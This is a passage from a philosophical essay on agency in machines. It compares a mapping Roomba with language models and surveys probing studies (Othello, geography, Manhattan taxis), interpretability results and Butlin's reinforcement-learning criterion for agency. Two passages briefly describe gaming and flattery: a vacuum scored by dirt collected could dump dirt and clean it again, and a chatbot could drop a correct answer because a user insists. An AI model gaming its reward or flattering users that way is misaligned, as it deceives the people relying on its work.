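The second reading raises the probability less than the first, and no number of readings brings it to 1. But the calculation is valid only if the errors in the readings are independent. A laser beam that passes through a glass door will do so every time, and each reading will raise the map's probability that the way is clear.

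The robot's movements provide evidence too. Moravec points out in *Sensor Fusion in Certainty Grids for Mobile Robots* that any area the robot has driven across is almost certainly empty, so the program can lower the values of those cells. Hitting something is evidence that a cell is blocked. A bump would let the robot detect the glass door that the laser could not. Bumping was still part of how the 980 got around, judging by Leswing's (2015) review, *Roomba 980 robot smarter, yet still dumb enough to bash into walls*.

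### When somebody moves a chair

Suppose four readings of "blocked" have raised the occupancy probability of the cell under a chair leg to about 0.97, and then somebody moves the chair across the room. The map now shows an obstacle where there is none, and open floor where the chair stands. The robot steers around the empty spot and then drives into the chair.

Only the map can explain why the robot detours around the empty patch, so the robot has made the kind of error that Bennett requires for belief. A robot that only bounces off obstacles would drive straight across the patch.

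The robot can correct both errors. The bump raises the value of the cell where the chair now is. Five sensor readings through the old position lower the value there from 0.97 to 0.93, 0.84, 0.7, 0.5 and finally 0.3. After that, a program that steers around cells above 0.5 will send the robot across the patch again. The robot thus behaves differently in the same place because of feedback it received.

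The robot can make this correction only if it can sense the old position from a distance. If it had only a bumper and avoided every cell marked as blocked, it would never return to the empty patch and find out that it was clear. Autocorrection has the same weakness once it has added an exception.

A map built from many readings can also be slow to change. After 100 readings of "blocked", it would take 100 readings of "free" to bring the estimate back to 0.5. The usual formula assumes a static world, as the University of Washington lecture slides *Mapping* make explicit, so new readings count as evidence that the old ones were faulty, when in fact both were right at the time. For changing surroundings, the software guide *Bayesian Occupancy Grids* recommends letting old evidence fade. Even then, when the chair moves, one number in a plain grid goes down and another goes up, but nothing in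 the grid represents the two changes as the movement of one object.

Whether this counts as the stronger kind of adaptation depends on what one calls the rule, as Abel and colleagues would expect. If the rule is "avoid cells that are probably blocked", it stays the same and only the map changes. If the rule is the route the robot takes from a given spot, the robot has revised it. Either way, the robot adapts more than a thermostat does because it keeps a record of the room.

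### The charger, the dirt and the unfinished floor

A robot with a map still needs a destination to set its direction. Russell and Norvig make this point with an automated taxi. Two taxis could be in the same place at the same time but have different destinations, so the destination must be part of each taxi's internal state. Similarly, two Roombas could be on the same spot with identical maps, one heading for uncleaned carpet and the other returning to its charger.

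The robot's most animal-like behaviour is returning to its charger. iRobot says that the 980 runs for up to two hours, goes back to its base to recharge, and then resumes until the cleaning is done. The low-battery signal may be only a trigger, since it has one cause and its effect is to start the journey back. But while the destination is fixed, the route depends on where the robot is and what the map shows, and a robot that plans its route on a map can choose another if a door is closed. The destination also has the right direction of fit, because when the robot isn't at its charger, it moves itself rather than changing the map.

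The robot's behavior after charging is better evidence of a motivation. It leaves the charger because part of the floor remains uncovered. A full battery alone doesn't explain this, because the robot stays on the charger with a full battery when the job is done. A target (covering the whole floor) and a record of what it has covered together explain why it sets out, where it goes and when it stops.

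Dirt sensing is weaker evidence of agency, although it seems closer to the purpose of a vacuum cleaner. The 980 has optical and acoustic sensors that detect heavy concentrations of debris, and it cleans those areas more intensively. If a strong signal simply triggers an extra pass, the robot is working like a doorbell circuit. If it kept going over the spot until the signal fell below a set level, it would be acting like a thermostat, with that level as its target.

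The difference between covering a floor and cleaning it matters because a robot can do the first without the second. Shortly before the original Roomba went into production, Jones's team ran the latest prototype over some test dirt. The robot drove over the dirt as it was supposed to, but the dirt stayed where it was. It was the engineers who noticed the failure. To find the cause, Jones had to scatter crushed Cheerios on a glass table and watch the brush from underneath, and the team then fixed the problem by extending the cover around the brush.

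A mapping robot could fail in the same way if its fan blew dust out instead of sucking it in. If it measured its progress only by the floor it had covered, it would spread dust over every room, record the job as complete and go back to its charger. It would not pass Kenton and colleagues' test with respect to cleaning, because it would not change its policy if its actions affected the dust differently. It would do better with respect to getting around the room, since it would stop using a route that turned out to be blocked. So if the robot has a goal, it is probably to cover the floor, although its owner and designers want the floor to be clean.

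Russell and Norvig distinguish a performance measure, which designers use to judge a system, from any goal inside the system. Their reflex cleaner performs as well as possible by one such measure (a point for each clean square at each step, with no penalty for moving), although nothing in its program represents clean squares as a goal. They also warn against scoring a cleaner by how much dirt it picks up, since it could then score well by dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again.

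### A low-level agent or an advanced tool?

The computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton think that a robot vacuum cleaner can be an agent of a modest sort. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper that they updated in July 2026, do not look for a single definition. They list seven capacities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser extent:

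1. Representation of the environment, the system's own state and the behaviours open to it.
2. Goal-directedness, which means having goals or values and using resources to pursue them.
3. Expectation, or assigning expected values to the available behaviours.
4. Decision-making, or selecting a behaviour by its expected value or some other criterion.
5. Planning and self-monitoring over a sequence of actions.
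6. Learning from differences between what the system expected and what happened.
7. Autonomy, or exercising the other six more or less without outside control.

Their vacuum cleaner learns a map by wandering at random, starts up periodically to check how dusty the floor is, and turns itself on or off accordingly. They place it low on these scales, near the larva of a sponge, which can swim towards light and find a place on a reef to settle but cannot plan. Still, they see little reason to deny either the vacuum cleaner or the larva "some title to being an agent", provided that people keep the limits in mind. Both use information and internal resources to accomplish a task, which a speck of dust drifting around the room does not, even if it follows the same path as the vacuum cleaner. They think a light switch that responds to motion has only the most basic form of agency.

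Chai and Railton do not go through the seven capacities one by one for the vacuum cleaner. A robot like the 980 clearly has the first. It partly has the second and fifth, because it continues working towards a covered floor after an interruption. Correcting its map after hitting a chair is a simple case of the sixth. The third is doubtful, since a robot can follow parallel lines without comparing the value of different routes. The vacuum cleaner is autonomous in that it works without supervision, but its owner starts it or sets its schedule.

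The verdict therefore depends partly on which machine they have in mind. Their vacuum cleaner monitors dust and acts to reduce it, so a clean floor is more plausibly its goal than the 980's. It would be least plausible as the goal of the original Roomba, which has no map and no record of what it has left to clean. The verdict also depends on their view that agency comes in degrees, so that a system can have a little of it without passing any particular threshold.

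List seems less generous when he says that some weaker systems may be advanced tools, but he says this while discussing which machines create new problems for society. He groups robotic floor cleaners with pre-programmed factory robots, and contrasts them with driverless cars and with medical, financial and military systems that make high-stakes decisions. A vacuum cleaner might count as a tool here simply because little depends on what it does.

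There is a good case that the Roomba 980 meets List's three conditions for agency. Its map is a representational state, its target of a covered floor is plausibly a motivational state, and it moves around the house on the basis of both. The manufacturer set the target, but List's conditions don't rule that out. The case for the original Roomba is much weaker, because even if its bump average counts as a representation, nothing in the robot specifies a covered floor or any other result.

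Calling the 980 a tool also does not show whether it is an agent, because something can be both. A farmer uses a sheepdog to move sheep, and the dog has goals and beliefs of its own.

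## Does a chatbot represent the world, or only text?

The Roomba 980 maps a room from sensor readings. A language model by itself has no sensors, and it learned by predicting text. A sceptic can therefore argue that it tracks only which words tend to appear together. On this view, a chatbot that names Paris as the capital of France has no inner state that stands for either place, only a detailed record of how people use the two words.

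Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made this argument in 2020 with a story about an octopus. The philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) retell the story in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* and try to answer the argument. Two people on separate islands send each other messages by telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus listens in until it can imitate either of them. It has never seen a tree, but it knows which words people use around the word "tree". Then one of the people invents a catapult and describes it to the other. The sceptics say that the octopus cannot understand what a catapult is or predict how one works, because it has only ever had signals on a cable.

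Good answers from a chatbot do not prove that it represents the world. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, compares chatbots with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but was responding to unintentional cues from its handler. When a child passes a psychological test, we can infer that the child understands something, partly because we know that children's brains work much like adults' brains. We have no such knowledge about language models, and the answers may have been in their training data, which covers much of the internet. Grzankowski concludes that researchers have to look at what happens inside the model, and a representation-based definition of agency requires this too.

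### Four theories of representation

Before looking inside, one needs to know what would count as finding a representation. Philosophers have several theories about this.

On an informational theory, a state represents something only if it carries information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. Fred Dretske's strict version requires the state to make the fact certain, while looser versions require only that it make the fact more probable. To represent the world, a language model would need internal activity that varies with the facts, so that someone who saw only that activity could tell what the facts were.

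On causal theories, what a state represents depends on its causes or effects. A photograph of one identical twin is a picture of that twin and not the other, even if it resembles both equally, because only that twin stood in front of the camera. Jerry Fodor also required that a representation have effects of its own on behaviour. To represent cats, a language model would need some causal route from cats to its inner activity, and this activity would have to affect what it writes.

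On a structural theory, a system's states represent things only if the relations among the states mirror the relations among those things. For example, towns that are close together in a country are close together on a map of it. Likewise, a model's states for Paris, Brussels and Tokyo would have to be related in a way that matches where the cities are.

Teleosemantic theories add a requirement about a state's history. A state represents what it has the function of tracking, and it gets this function from a process of selection. Toads have a perceptual state that responds to small, dark, moving objects because earlier toads with such a state caught more flies. For a state in a language model to represent something, training must have favoured that state because it tracked that thing.

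Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet key conditions of all four theories. They think a long causal route is enough. Cats cause people to write about cats, and the writing shapes the model. They compare training to natural selection, because training keeps the weights that reduce errors in prediction. They do not think it matters that training changes weights in a chosen direction while mutations are random. They also do not think it matters that the training task is to predict words, since tracking the world may be a good way to predict them. For example, a model predicting the next word of a physics textbook would do better with states that track physical quantities.

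This shows only that training on text could produce representations of the world. Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm view about the octopus, because the story does not describe what goes on inside it. They also accept that the conditions come in degrees and that a Roomba may meet some of them to some extent, though they think language models do so to a higher degree. Their case therefore depends on experiments.

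### Tracking a game of Othello

The best-known experiment used a small network and the board game Othello instead of a chatbot and ordinary language. Two players place discs on a board of 64 squares, and a player who encloses a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own flips the enclosed discs. A disc can therefore change colour several times without anybody playing on its square again.

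Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network of the kind used in chatbots on lists of moves from a board game. They gave it no rules and never showed it the board. Each move was one of 60 arbitrary symbols, and the network's only task was to predict the next one. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network.

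Every game of Othello starts with one of four moves. The researchers trained another copy of the network without any of the games that started with one of those moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02%, so the network was not just reproducing games it had memorized.

Li and colleagues used probes to find out whether the network kept track of the board. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a given fact off a network's internal activity, in this case whether a square was black, white or empty. The best probe misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with roughly 26% for similar probes on an untrained network.

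The low error rate shows that information about the board was present in the network, but not that the network used it. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the network's activity might simply preserve the list of moves. The probe, which was trained separately on real boards, might then have learned the rules of Othello and worked out the colours from those moves.

Li and colleagues therefore altered the network's activity in the middle of a prediction. For example, if the probe read the square E6 as white, they adjusted the activity until the probe read E6 as black and the other squares as before, then let the network finish. Changing one disc's colour changes which moves are legal. If the network was using the board state, it should now predict moves that are legal on the altered board, even though the moves it had received led to the original one.

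They tried this on 1,000 positions that can arise in a real game and 1,000 that cannot. For each position, they counted the legal moves the network missed and the illegal ones it included, judging legality by the altered board. Without the alteration, the network averaged 2.68 errors on the possible positions and 2.59 on the impossible ones. With it, the averages fell to 0.12 and 0.06.

The alteration is better evidence than the probe because it shows that the inner state guides what the network does. After the alteration, the network predicts a move that would be illegal in the game it has been following. To explain why, we have to mention a board on which E6 is black, and no such board exists outside the network. Bennett requires this kind of error for belief, although here the experimenters caused it.

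One weakness of the original study was that only fairly complex probes worked. Simple linear probes, which just add up the network's activity with different weights, were wrong about more than 20% of squares. A complex probe can compute more of the answer itself, which made the first explanation harder to rule out. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), found that linear probes work if they look for whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. The network records discs this way rather than as black or white. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) draws the general lesson that a model's variables may not be the ones researchers expect.

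The way the network uses the board to choose its moves seems less tidy. Goldstein and Levinstein cite evidence that it relies on thousands of separate rules instead of a few general ones. The network therefore looks a little like thousands of doorbell circuits, except that its rules all respond to the same record of the board.

How much the result shows about chatbots is disputed. The computer scientist Andrew Ng took it as evidence that large language models build models of the world, and connected this with understanding. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the network uses a representation within the game but denies that calling it a "world model" establishes anything more. Goldstein and Levinstein are also cautious, because the rules of Othello resemble a grammar that permits some sequences of symbols and forbids others. Cities and dates are a harder test, because the rules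 of a language don't reveal where Paris is.

### Where is Paris?

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a map of the world from Llama-2, a family of language models trained only on text. They ran the names of 39,585 places through the models and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the models' internal activity. They scored the probes by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. On places left out of training, the probes for the largest model scored 0.91. Probes for the same model scored 0.84 for the years in which historical figures died, but only 0.36 for places within New York City.

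Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that the geography might come from the probe rather than the model. A probe could score highly by learning each country's coordinates during its own training, even if the model only had one state for being in France, another for being in Japan, and so on, with no information about where these countries are. They therefore trained probes with a whole country left out. These probes tended to place the missing country in the right direction but not in the right position, which Gurnee and Tegmark considered weak evidence that the model itself contained some geography.

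Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, found a good deal of geographic information in static word vectors, which are much simpler than language models. A static word vector is a list of numbers that summarises which words tend to appear near a given word. A computer calculates these vectors once from a large body of text, and no network processes the place name. Probes on them scored between 0.50 and 0.59 for coordinates. Probes on vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which distinguish between places that share a name, scored 0.79.

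Barenholtz also looked at which words made this possible. The names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while the names of western places were closer to American universities such as UCLA and Purdue. Llama-2 was more accurate, but mostly because it was better at putting places in the right country. Guessing the average position of the correct country would score about 0.96, and even Llama-2 was poor at ordering places within a country.

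Llama-2 can track places by tracking words, because the way people use place names partly reflects where the places are. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) reports that how often two place names appear together depends mainly on how far apart the places are, and that this is enough to give word vectors a map-like arrangement. Somebody who had never left home could similarly use travellers' letters to draw a rough map of the places they describe.

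The sceptic's contrast between tracking words and tracking the world is therefore less sharp than it seems. But the word vectors also show how easily something can satisfy an informational or structural theory. A file of word vectors carries information about cities and mirrors their layout, but it uses neither the information nor the structure, so it has no representations in the sense that matters for agency. The question is whether Llama-2 uses what it encodes about geography. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that a successful probe does not show this, but they also found individual neurons whose activity follows a place's location or a work's date, which they regard as strong evidence of use. Barenholtz's comparison does not cover experiments that alter a model's activity. The evidence of use is more direct for Othello than for geography, although geography is closer to what the sceptic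 doubts.

### Good predictions from an incoherent map

A network may also use an inner map that makes little sense. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains why correct predictions can hide this. Its example is a version of Connect 4 with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, in which the players continue until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random has no information about the board, but it will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full.

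The researchers trained networks on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, each with a start, a destination and a sequence of compass directions. Some networks trained on the shortest routes and others on random wandering. They did well by the usual measures. Nearly 100% of their predicted turns were legal, and a probe could identify the current intersection more than 90% of the time. The network trained on the shortest routes found the shortest path for 97% of new journeys.

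Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the networks treated an intersection as the same place however they reached it. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations should be possible. Out of a perfect score of 1, the network trained on the shortest routes scored 0.10 and the one trained on random wandering scored 0.50.

They also tried to reconstruct the street map implied by the second network's directions. The resulting map had streets at impossible angles and flyovers that do not exist. Occasional errors could not explain this, because when the researchers added errors at the same rate to correct directions, the reconstructed map still looked much like Manhattan.

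The faults had practical effects when the researchers replaced some of the networks' chosen turns with random legal ones, as if the driver had met a detour. With 1% of turns replaced, the network trained on the shortest routes produced a valid journey only 69% of the time, and with 10% replaced, only 8% of the time. The network trained on random wandering still produced a valid journey 97% of the time when half the turns were replaced.

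The Othello results also varied with the training games. The network trained on random games did well on the coherence tests, while one trained on championship games did badly. So these findings do not undermine the original Othello experiment. They suggest that a network forms a more coherent map if its training includes unusual positions as well as common ones.

In a later experiment, reported in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on planetary orbits in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). By Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them. The researchers trained the network further to predict this force, then searched for the formula that best fitted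 its predictions. They got a different formula for each sample of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not include distance. The same search found Newton's law when they applied it to a simple model that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

The researchers also ran a small test on three commercial language models of the time, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model the coordinates of an orbit and ten values of the force, without saying that the values were forces, and asked it to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor, but a model could fail to recognise a force in an unlabelled column of numbers and still have some representation of gravity.

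It is unclear how much these failures matter for agency. An inaccurate representation is still a representation, and a representation-based definition does not require an agent to represent the laws of nature. The Roomba 980, for example, gets around a room without representing Newton's laws.

The taxi experiment is a bigger problem because it casts doubt on whether the network has a map at all. The vacuum cleaner updates the same cells of its grid whether it approaches a sofa from the left or the right. If a network behaves differently at the same corner depending on how it got there, it may have no single state that stands for the corner, only many states that stand for routes. The probe's success at identifying the intersection does not settle this, because one could also work out the intersection from the route.

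### Inside commercial models

Researchers built the Othello and taxi-journey networks specifically for their experiments. A commercial chatbot is trained on far more varied text, which may give it a more coherent map of the world or just more patterns to copy.

In 2025 researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, turned particular inputs into outputs. As Goldstein and Levinstein describe the results, the same features of the model's activity responded to a concept in English, French and Chinese, and the model used separate machinery for each language only at the end. This is difficult to explain if the model tracks only which words go together, since the words are different in each language. Because the model can use the same state for many purposes, these features are more like a town map than a doorbell circuit. The model also answered some questions by combining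 facts it had stored separately.

When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, it activated candidates for the final rhyme before it began the second line. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the model represents where the line will end and uses this to shape the words in between. But here it is representing its own future text, so the finding is not evidence that it represents anything outside the text.

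Researchers have also studied emotions in newer models. In 2026 a group reported that the activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 revealed which emotion a character in a story was feeling, even when the story did not name it, and that these inner states influenced the model's behaviour. Barenholtz could not test the original stories because nobody had released them, but he got good results from word vectors on stories written to the same instructions. A story about grief contains many words associated with grief, even if "grief" is not among them. He leaves open the findings about behaviour, which word vectors cannot reproduce because they produce no behaviour. As in the geography studies, information is often easy to find, and evidence that the model uses it is more important.

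### What is a chatbot's environment?

Under List's definition, an agent interacts with its environment on the basis of its representations. A chatbot must therefore represent the environment it interacts with. At least three things could count as that environment: the world described in its training text, the current conversation and the person in it, and, if the chatbot has access to tools, its immediate surroundings.

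Llama-2's geography is of the world described in its training text. It covers the whole planet, whereas the Roomba 980's map covers one home. But the Roomba's map includes the robot's own position and changes when someone moves a chair. If a town moved its railway station, Llama-2 would not change, because its weights are fixed. Having a state for Paris also does not enable the model to do anything there. In this respect its geography is like an atlas, which may be accurate and useful without being about the reader's surroundings.

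An agent can use such knowledge. To look for tea in a shop, List needed to know that shops sell tea, which he could believe without having seen any particular shop. But he also needed to know where he was and what was in front of him. The definition requires this second kind of knowledge, and a chatbot that represented only the world of its training text would lack it.

In an ordinary chat, the conversation is a better candidate for the environment a chatbot represents. The chatbot receives messages, and its replies affect what the user writes next. The Othello experiment is more relevant to representing a conversation than to representing geography. The network learned the game during training, but it represented the board in the game it was currently following, and that board changed with every move. The Manhattan networks had to represent both the streets and the taxi's current location.

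There is similar evidence for language models. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, used probes to find the positions of objects described in a text, then altered the models' activity to test whether the models used this information. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), researchers arranged the names of fruits in a layout that the model never saw. They gave it a list in which each fruit was next to the previous one in the layout, followed by a few examples of moving two places to the right, such as from "lime" to "fig". To continue correctly with a new fruit, the model had to infer the layout from the list. It could not have learned the layout in training, because the researchers had invented it.

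A chatbot can be wrong about what the words in its context window describe. Suppose a user writes that she put her keys in a drawer and later that her brother moved them to a shelf. A model that still placed the keys in the drawer would be misrepresenting the situation, even though its context window contained every word of the conversation. This is a reply to a sceptic who could object that the conversation is only text, present in the context window just as stored text is present in a word processor.

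The user is also part of the world that a chatbot might represent. She may be joking, or know much less about a subject than her vocabulary suggests, and the chatbot may reply in a way that makes sense only if it has misjudged her. The experiments with scenes and fruits do not directly test whether a chatbot represents its user, because they concern what a text describes, not who wrote it. But researchers could apply the Othello method by looking for activity in the chatbot that varies with the user's expertise, altering it, and seeing whether the replies become simpler or more technical.

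A chatbot with access to tools also has surroundings that exist whether or not anyone writes about them. In a tool loop, it issues commands, reads the results and continues until a task is done. A coding agent is a chatbot that works on software in this way, and Goldstein and Levinstein say it seems natural to describe it as having beliefs about the current state of the code. They are less confident about a chatbot's dispositions to act than about its representations.

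Suppose a chatbot lists the files in a folder and finds one called "settings". While it is busy with something else, the user deletes the file. The chatbot then issues a command to open the file and gets an error message. The file cannot explain the command, because it no longer exists. The chatbot issued the command because its out-of-date record of the folder still includes the file, just as the vacuum cleaner steers around a chair that is no longer there.

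The sceptic's original argument is much weaker here. The list of files reaches the chatbot as text, but the files caused the list, as a wall causes a robot's laser readings. The octopus would be in a similar position if it could operate the catapult by cable and receive a signal showing where the stone had landed. It would no longer depend on what people had said about catapults.

Still, Grzankowski's warning about behaviour applies to this example. A command to open "settings" is likely text after a list that includes that file, so a system that tracked only word patterns might also produce it. The experiments on described scenes and invented layouts make this explanation less plausible, because they suggest that language models can form and use representations of what their context describes, which in this case includes a list of files.

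The two machines also keep their records in different places. The vacuum cleaner stores its map and updates it. The chatbot's weights stay the same, and its record of the folder depends on the list in the context window. If the software removes the list to make room for newer text, the chatbot may have to look in the folder again. Whether the list counts as an inner state therefore depends on whether the context window is part of the system or part of its surroundings. The list is an input if the system is the network alone, but for the whole chatbot it is a kind of memory of the folder in which the chatbot is working.

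## Does a chatbot adapt to feedback?

A chatbot that tries to open a deleted file gets an error message. The message is feedback, because the chatbot's own command produced it. If the chatbot then lists the folder again and opens the right file, it has adapted, since the feedback changed what it did and the change helped. But its weights haven't changed, and it may make the same mistake in another conversation. So whether a chatbot passes the feedback test depends on how long a change has to last and whether the network itself has to change.

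### Tasks, conversations and training

Within a single task, a chatbot can correct an action. For example, it may write a short program, run it in a tool loop, read that one line failed, and rewrite the line. This is the weaker form of adaptation, like a driver steering back from the kerb. It works only if the chatbot receives some result. If a user reads one answer and leaves, the chatbot doesn't find out whether the answer was useful.

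During a conversation, a chatbot can change how it responds to a whole class of requests. Suppose a user asks for a bread recipe, gets one in cups, and replies that she only has scales. The chatbot will probably give weights in grams from then on, even for other dishes. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that cannot multiply until an instruction in its context window explains how to do it by repeated addition.

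This looks like the stronger form of adaptation, because the chatbot now responds differently to the same request. Whether it is depends, as with the vacuum cleaner's map, on what counts as the rule. The network still computes the same function of the text in its context window, which now includes a remark about scales. But if the system is the whole chatbot, including the window, its rule for answering recipe requests has changed.

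A change counts as an adaptation only if the system does better by some standard. If a chatbot gives up a correct answer because a user insists it is wrong, it may do better at pleasing her, but its answer becomes less accurate.

The slowest kind of change is training, which alters the chatbot's weights. A user who corrects a deployed chatbot does not alter its weights. The company may use her conversation to train a later version, but that does not change the chatbot she is talking to.

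Stored memories are an intermediate case. A chatbot can save a note that the user has only scales, and so carry a change made in one conversation over to others. Like autocorrection's list of exceptions, the note is a stored record that changes later behaviour. But an exception stops only one correction, while a note about a nut allergy can affect a cake recipe, a choice of restaurant and a packing list.

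A deployed chatbot can correct itself within a task and change over a conversation, and if it has stored memories, it can keep some of those changes. Some philosophers think the training that produced its weights matters more for agency than anything that happens afterwards.

### Dretske's criteria

Fred Dretske, who denied that thermostats are agents because they have not learned to turn on the heating, held that an action is behaviour governed by thought. Butlin sets out his criteria as three conditions on an output:

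1. The system has inner states of some type that correlate with a feature of the environment.
2. The system learns to produce the output when it is in such a state.
3. It learns this partly because the state correlates with that feature.

For example, a bird pecks at various things and finds that red pellets taste good. Its visual system enters a certain state when it sees a red pellet, and the bird learns to peck when in that state. If the state had not occurred when red pellets were present, pecking would not have brought the bird tasty food, and it would not have learned to peck in response to the state. Dretske concluded that the state has become a belief that a red pellet is there, and that the bird pecks because of what the belief is about.

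Butlin objects that AlexNet, the image classifier, meets these conditions too. During training, AlexNet receives a picture and assigns a probability to each of 1,000 categories. An automatic procedure compares these probabilities with the correct label and adjusts the weights. After enough pictures, some pattern of activity in the network correlates with pandas and causes it to give the category "panda" a high probability. Training strengthened this link because the pattern correlated with pandas. DQN, the network that plays Atari games, also learns to respond selectively to what is on the screen, so Dretske's criteria don't distinguish it from AlexNet.

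Butlin thinks they should, because AlexNet pursues no goal. Somebody could reply that AlexNet is a very minimal agent. His argument therefore depends on the judgement that AlexNet isn't an agent, which he supports by identifying a difference in how the two networks learn.

### Two training objectives

AlexNet learned by supervised learning, in which each training example comes with the correct output. A common form of supervised learning looks for the weights that minimise

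*L*(θ) = −Σᵢ log *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ; θ)

θ stands for the network's weights, *x*ᵢ is the input in example *i*, and *y*ᵢ is the correct output. The term *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ; θ) is the probability that a network with weights θ assigns to the correct output, and Σᵢ means summing over all the examples. The logarithm of a probability is 0 if the probability is 1 and negative if it is lower, so *L* is small when the network assigns high probabilities to the correct outputs. Language model pretraining has the same form, where *x*ᵢ is a stretch of text and *y*ᵢ is the next token.

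DQN learned by reinforcement learning, which looks for the weights that maximise

*J*(θ) = E[*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …]

Here *r*₁ is the reward after the system's first output, *r*₂ the reward after its second, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less. E means the average over all the ways the interaction might go if the system chooses its outputs using the weights θ.

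Unlike AlexNet's labels, DQN's moves affect the inputs it receives later, so only DQN can learn to choose outputs for the later rewards they make possible. Butlin calls an output's contribution to later rewards its instrumental value.

On his view, something is an agent if and only if it has learned to produce some of its outputs selectively, through a process sensitive to instrumental value. This process must be influenced by information about which inputs follow which outputs, and must work to promote some form of feedback, such as reward, over a whole episode of interaction.

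Learning from rewards is not enough to make a program an agent. Suppose a program repeatedly chooses between slot machines and learns which one pays best. Its choices do not change the situation it faces, so it has no effects on later inputs to exploit. Butlin says that such programs are generally not agents. A chatbot whose training scores each reply separately is in much the same position, at least if a whole reply counts as a single output.

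### Answering or asking

Suppose half the people who ask a chatbot when the football season starts mean American football and the other half mean soccer. A chatbot that answers immediately will satisfy users half the time. One that first asks which sport they mean will satisfy them nine times in ten, since a few users will give up or misunderstand the question.

People who rate chatbots' replies may see only the next reply. An answer looks helpful, but a question doesn't give the user anything yet. The following comparison of the two options uses invented ratings.

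| First reply | Average rating of that reply alone | Chance that the user gets what she wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Ask which sport | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Training makes the chatbot answer if the reward is the rating of a single reply, but makes it ask questions if the reward is 1 when the user ends up with what she wanted and 0 otherwise.

In the second case, the reward comes only at the end, so the training method has to pass credit back to the question. DQN's method does this by keeping an estimate, *Q*(*s*, *a*), of the total reward that will follow from output *a* in situation *s*. After each output it moves the estimate in the direction of an error,

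*r* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

where *r* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the new situation and *a*′ is the output with the highest estimate there. Suppose the system already estimates that answering a clarified question is worth 0.9, its estimate for asking is 0, and γ is 1. When it asks, it gets no immediate reward, so the error is 0 + 0.9 − 0 = 0.9, and the estimate for asking goes up. Repeated updates bring it to 0.9, where the error is zero. The estimate for answering at once settles at 0.5. If later rewards count for less, asking is worth 0.9γ, which is still better than 0.5 as long as γ is more than about 0.56.

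Developers of chatbots mostly use other algorithms, but they still have to choose between rewarding single replies and rewarding whole conversations. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspected that leading chatbots so rarely asked questions because of the usual way of collecting ratings. They trained models on preferences that took into account what happened after a simulated user had answered a chatbot's question. These preferences favored a direct answer when a question did no better. The models scored 4–5% higher than models trained on preferences over single replies on a measure of how well their answers matched those that different users wanted.

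Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, looked further ahead when rewarding a reply. For each possible reply, they had another language model play the user and continue the conversation for a few turns. They scored these simulated conversations for task success and how engaging they were, with a penalty for length, and used the average score as the reply's reward.

One of their examples resembles the football case. A user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplied code that also made everything lower case and removed common words, which the user had not requested. The other reply asked what the user needed. The code scored higher for helpfulness as a single reply, although it was wrong. Both replies scored zero for task success alone, because the question had not solved anything yet either. The forward-looking reward was much higher for the question.

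Wu and colleagues used these rewards to train a small model on programming conversations, then tested it on questions about passages of text. The trained model responded to 53% of the ambiguous questions with a request for clarification, up from 16% before training. The rate also rose for questions that were already clear, from about 10% to 28%. Part of the change was therefore a general increase in such requests, but the gap between the two rates grew from about 7 percentage points to 25. In a separate study of 201 people writing documents, users were more satisfied with the trained model than with the original and finished sooner.

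### What this implies for current chatbots

Butlin argued in 2022 that a language model that has only been pretrained is not an agent. When people use the model, each token it produces becomes part of its next input, so it could benefit from choosing tokens for their effects. But its outputs never affected its inputs during pretraining, so it could not have learned to do this.

Such a model might still ask about the football season, because the people who wrote its training text asked questions like that to find out what somebody meant. Butlin discusses a similar case, in which engineers use supervised learning to train a network to copy everything a reinforcement-learning system does. He denies that the copy is an agent. The original system produces its outputs because of their instrumental value, but the copy learned only to match examples.

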